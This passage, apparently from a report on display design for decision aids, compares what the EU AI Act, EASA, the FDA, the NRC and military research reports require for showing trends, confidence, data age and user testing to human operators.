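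Technical standards could fill in what the Act leaves open. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards on human oversight, accuracy and information for users, among other subjects (*General FAQ*). Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), opened a project in March 2026 to adopt one of the drafts, prEN 18229-3, which covers transparency and human oversight. The draft isn't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to include a rule such as "plot the last six hours". It must suit both a hospital score and a system that ranks job applicants, for whom a trend may mean nothing.

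### Aviation

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to civil aviation indirectly, because the EU must take them into account when it writes rules under its aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed guidance in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. The guidance isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for AI in aviation.

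EASA's guidance goes further than the AI Act on doubtful outputs. It calls for monitoring whether the system is still working under the conditions its designers intended. It also calls for procedures that pilots or controllers can follow when this monitoring, or monitoring of the output's confidence, indicates a problem. Users should also be warned of unsafe operating conditions in time to respond.

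Pairing a warning with a procedure makes sense, since several ward managers in Rollwagen and colleagues' study couldn't see what to do with an uncertainty band. The icing experiment also supports giving pilots good confidence information, but it tested a continuously updated graph, so it doesn't show how well pilots would respond to a warning that appears only when confidence is low.

### Clinical decision support in the United States

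The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision aids as medical devices and exempts others. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress created the exemption in 2016, with four criteria, and that the FDA's current guidance interpreting it, published on 6 January 2026, replaced a 2022 version. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it risks selling an unapproved device.

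The fourth criterion affects displays most. It requires that health professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* reports that the software should provide relevant information about the patient and other "knows/unknowns for consideration". The 2022 version gave missing and corrupted input data as examples of what a clinician might need to know. For the invented patient, "no new data since 12:00" would fit this description.

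The FDA seems to recognise that not everyone has time to investigate such unknowns. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the agency's view that software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth criterion because the clinician can't review its basis. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. The concern about time matches the decision argument that an interval has little value for someone who must act at once.

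However, the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", and the same software could support an unhurried decision for one patient and an urgent one for the next. In the running example, the model predicts deterioration over 12 hours, but at noon the patient's risk is projected to reach the alert level in 22 minutes, which may leave too little time to review the evidence.

The first criterion may even discourage developers from showing trends. As Cooley explains, the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system". In 2022 the FDA interpreted "pattern" to include sequential or repeated measurements of a signal, so software that calculates a trend from a continuous bedside monitor would probably need to meet the rules for medical devices. This precaution is reasonable because the calculation can go wrong, but a small company might leave the trend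 out to avoid the extra work, and the nurse would then have to estimate it by eye.

For software outside the exemption, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what manufacturers of AI-enabled devices should include in their applications to the agency. It recommends describing the user interface and has appendices on transparency and usability testing. It therefore covers whether people can use a particular screen more fully than the exemption criteria do, although it doesn't prescribe a trend arrow or an uncertainty band.

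### Proposals from researchers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published several reports on military decision aids. Most of their recommendations concern training and organisation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends consistent interface design, standards for what users must understand, and regular reviews of how organisations use automation.

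The report's choice of remedy may depend partly on a misreading of the Vincennes case. Like Kahn's later paper with Horowitz and Samotin, the report mistakenly says that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. If it had, training the crew to use that identification would be an obvious response. But the crew had only raw values to interpret, so a better display is at least as important as better training.

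In the report's other military case, the US Army's Patriot missile system misclassified two coalition aircraft in 2003, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues emphasise that Army doctrine and drills taught operators to react quickly and trust the system, and in some of the incidents a person confirmed the wrong identification. However, the official review they cite blamed the displays and software as well as the operating philosophy. Even well-trained operators need information on the screen that lets them check the system's identification.

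The pilots' confusion over colours in Knecht's weather experiment is a good reason to want consistent design, but military software is moving towards more customisation. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists user-made dashboards and control panels among the defining functions of AI decision aids. Its main example, the Maven Smart System, had 20,000 active users by 2025. If each officer can choose their own colours and arrows, someone who takes over a colleague's screen may misread it. A standard could fix the meaning of the symbols and still let users arrange them.

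CSET's reports also differ on confidence estimates. One includes "confidence metrics" among the requirements that armed forces could set for AI used in decisions. In another, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that confidence estimates are often dubious, because a model can be wrong and highly confident. These positions are compatible if the requirement is for confidence figures that have been checked against actual results. An officer is probably better off with no confidence figure than with an unchecked one.

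*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* has the most specific advice on wording. In it, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare two ways of presenting the same forecast. A screen could show "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second because it describes evidence and leaves the prediction to the commander.

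The second version also lets the commander ask how many past cases there were. If unrest followed in 9 of 10 cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 60% to 98%. If it followed in 90 of 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%. According to the paper, there have been at most a few hundred uprisings to learn from, and far fewer will share the same indicators, so the display should include the count. Gurney, Wang and colleagues didn't test this wording, but their findings support showing this kind of record.

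Probasco and colleagues also call for extra scrutiny of projections that don't rest on well-understood physical laws. Software can project an aircraft's altitude one minute ahead from its climb rate with some confidence, but a projection of whether the pilot will attack depends on the pilot's intentions. If a display draws both projections as the same dotted line, users can't tell from the line that they differ in this way.

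Even so, they say that all five of their formal recommendations concern people rather than technology. The 2025 CSET report on military decision-making has much the same list: rules for when to use an aid, qualified operators, regular certification of units, an officer responsible for AI, and records of incidents. The case for requiring qualified operators is strongest where training includes long practice with immediate feedback, as in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Probasco and colleagues call for hands-on experience as well as classroom study, but operators rarely get such fast and reliable feedback in war.

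Incident records would be more useful if they included what was on the screen, which the Vincennes tapes only partly preserved. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the user made a mistake or the display failed to show the right thing.

Dreslin and Baweja, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, focus on how a model should communicate uncertainty to national security analysts. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that users benefit most when a system explains why it is uncertain, and they warn against overly complex visualisations. Their own contribution is a plan to interview analysts at four national laboratories, but they had not yet done the interviews when they published the plan in July 2025. Their advice is therefore a reasonable starting point for tests, but it is too early to treat it as a standard.

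In a study that Dreslin and Baweja review, Dhami, Witt and De Werd compared words and graphics for communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in the verbal phrases, but they interpreted every format inconsistently, which is a good reason not to prescribe a single format yet.

In medicine, Sheng and colleagues' 2025 review instead offers design patterns that developers can choose from. However, a pattern used in many published interfaces may still be hard to read.

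### Do older rules require trends and newer ones transparency?

The table compares the texts on six features. "No" means that the provision or proposal doesn't specifically call for the feature. The second row covers only the two documents' principle that information should be directly usable.

| Text | Trends | Rates | Projections | Confidence | Data age | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
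| NRC reactor rule | Yes, on demand | No | No, but must indicate approaching limits | No | No | No |
| "Directly usable" principle in NUREG-0700 and MIL-STD-1472 | If the task needs them | If users would have to calculate them | If users would have to calculate them | No | If users would have to calculate it | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | No | No | No | Only overall accuracy, in the instructions | No | No |
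| FDA's fourth criterion | No | No | No | Relevant unknowns | If it is a relevant unknown | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | No, but standards for user understanding |
| Probasco and colleagues | No | No | Extra scrutiny unless physical laws apply | As a past frequency | As a question for commanders | Qualification of operators |
| Dreslin and Baweja | No | No | No | Yes, with the reason | No | Interviews planned |

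The contrast between older and newer requirements is clearest between the NRC rule, which mentions trends, and the AI Act, which mentions transparency but doesn't specify the display. The contrast is weaker for the general design standards, which require a trend or rate only after someone has established that the operator needs it. EASA's guidance doesn't fit the pattern well either, because it is recent but fairly specific about monitoring confidence.

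Much of the difference comes from scope. The NRC was writing for one kind of control room, where engineers already knew which temperatures and pressures mattered. The AI Act covers recruitment, border control and medicine, and no single list of display features would suit them all, so its general wording is sensible. The gap is in standards for specific applications. A standard for hospital early-warning scores or plant monitoring could require a history, a data-age label or a calibration check without affecting other applications.

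The older approach is also incomplete, because the NRC rule covers what a console can show but not whether operators understand it. A console can therefore provide every required trend and still confuse its operators. For reactors, a companion guide, NUREG-0711, addresses this by calling for tests in which operators work through realistic scenarios with the complete control room.

A requirement to test displays with users would still let designers choose different formats. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one user in ten misreads a display, a test with 15 people has a 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79% chance of including at least one who does. With four people, as in Ljungberg and Kjellberg's paper mill study, the chance is 34%.

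Showing that users rarely misread a display takes more test users than finding a fault in it. To be 95% confident that fewer than one user in ten misreads the display, a manufacturer would need 29 users to all read it correctly, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The test users would also have to resemble the real operators and be as busy as they are. Otherwise, operators might still misread a display that passed the test when they are on a night shift with 20 patients.
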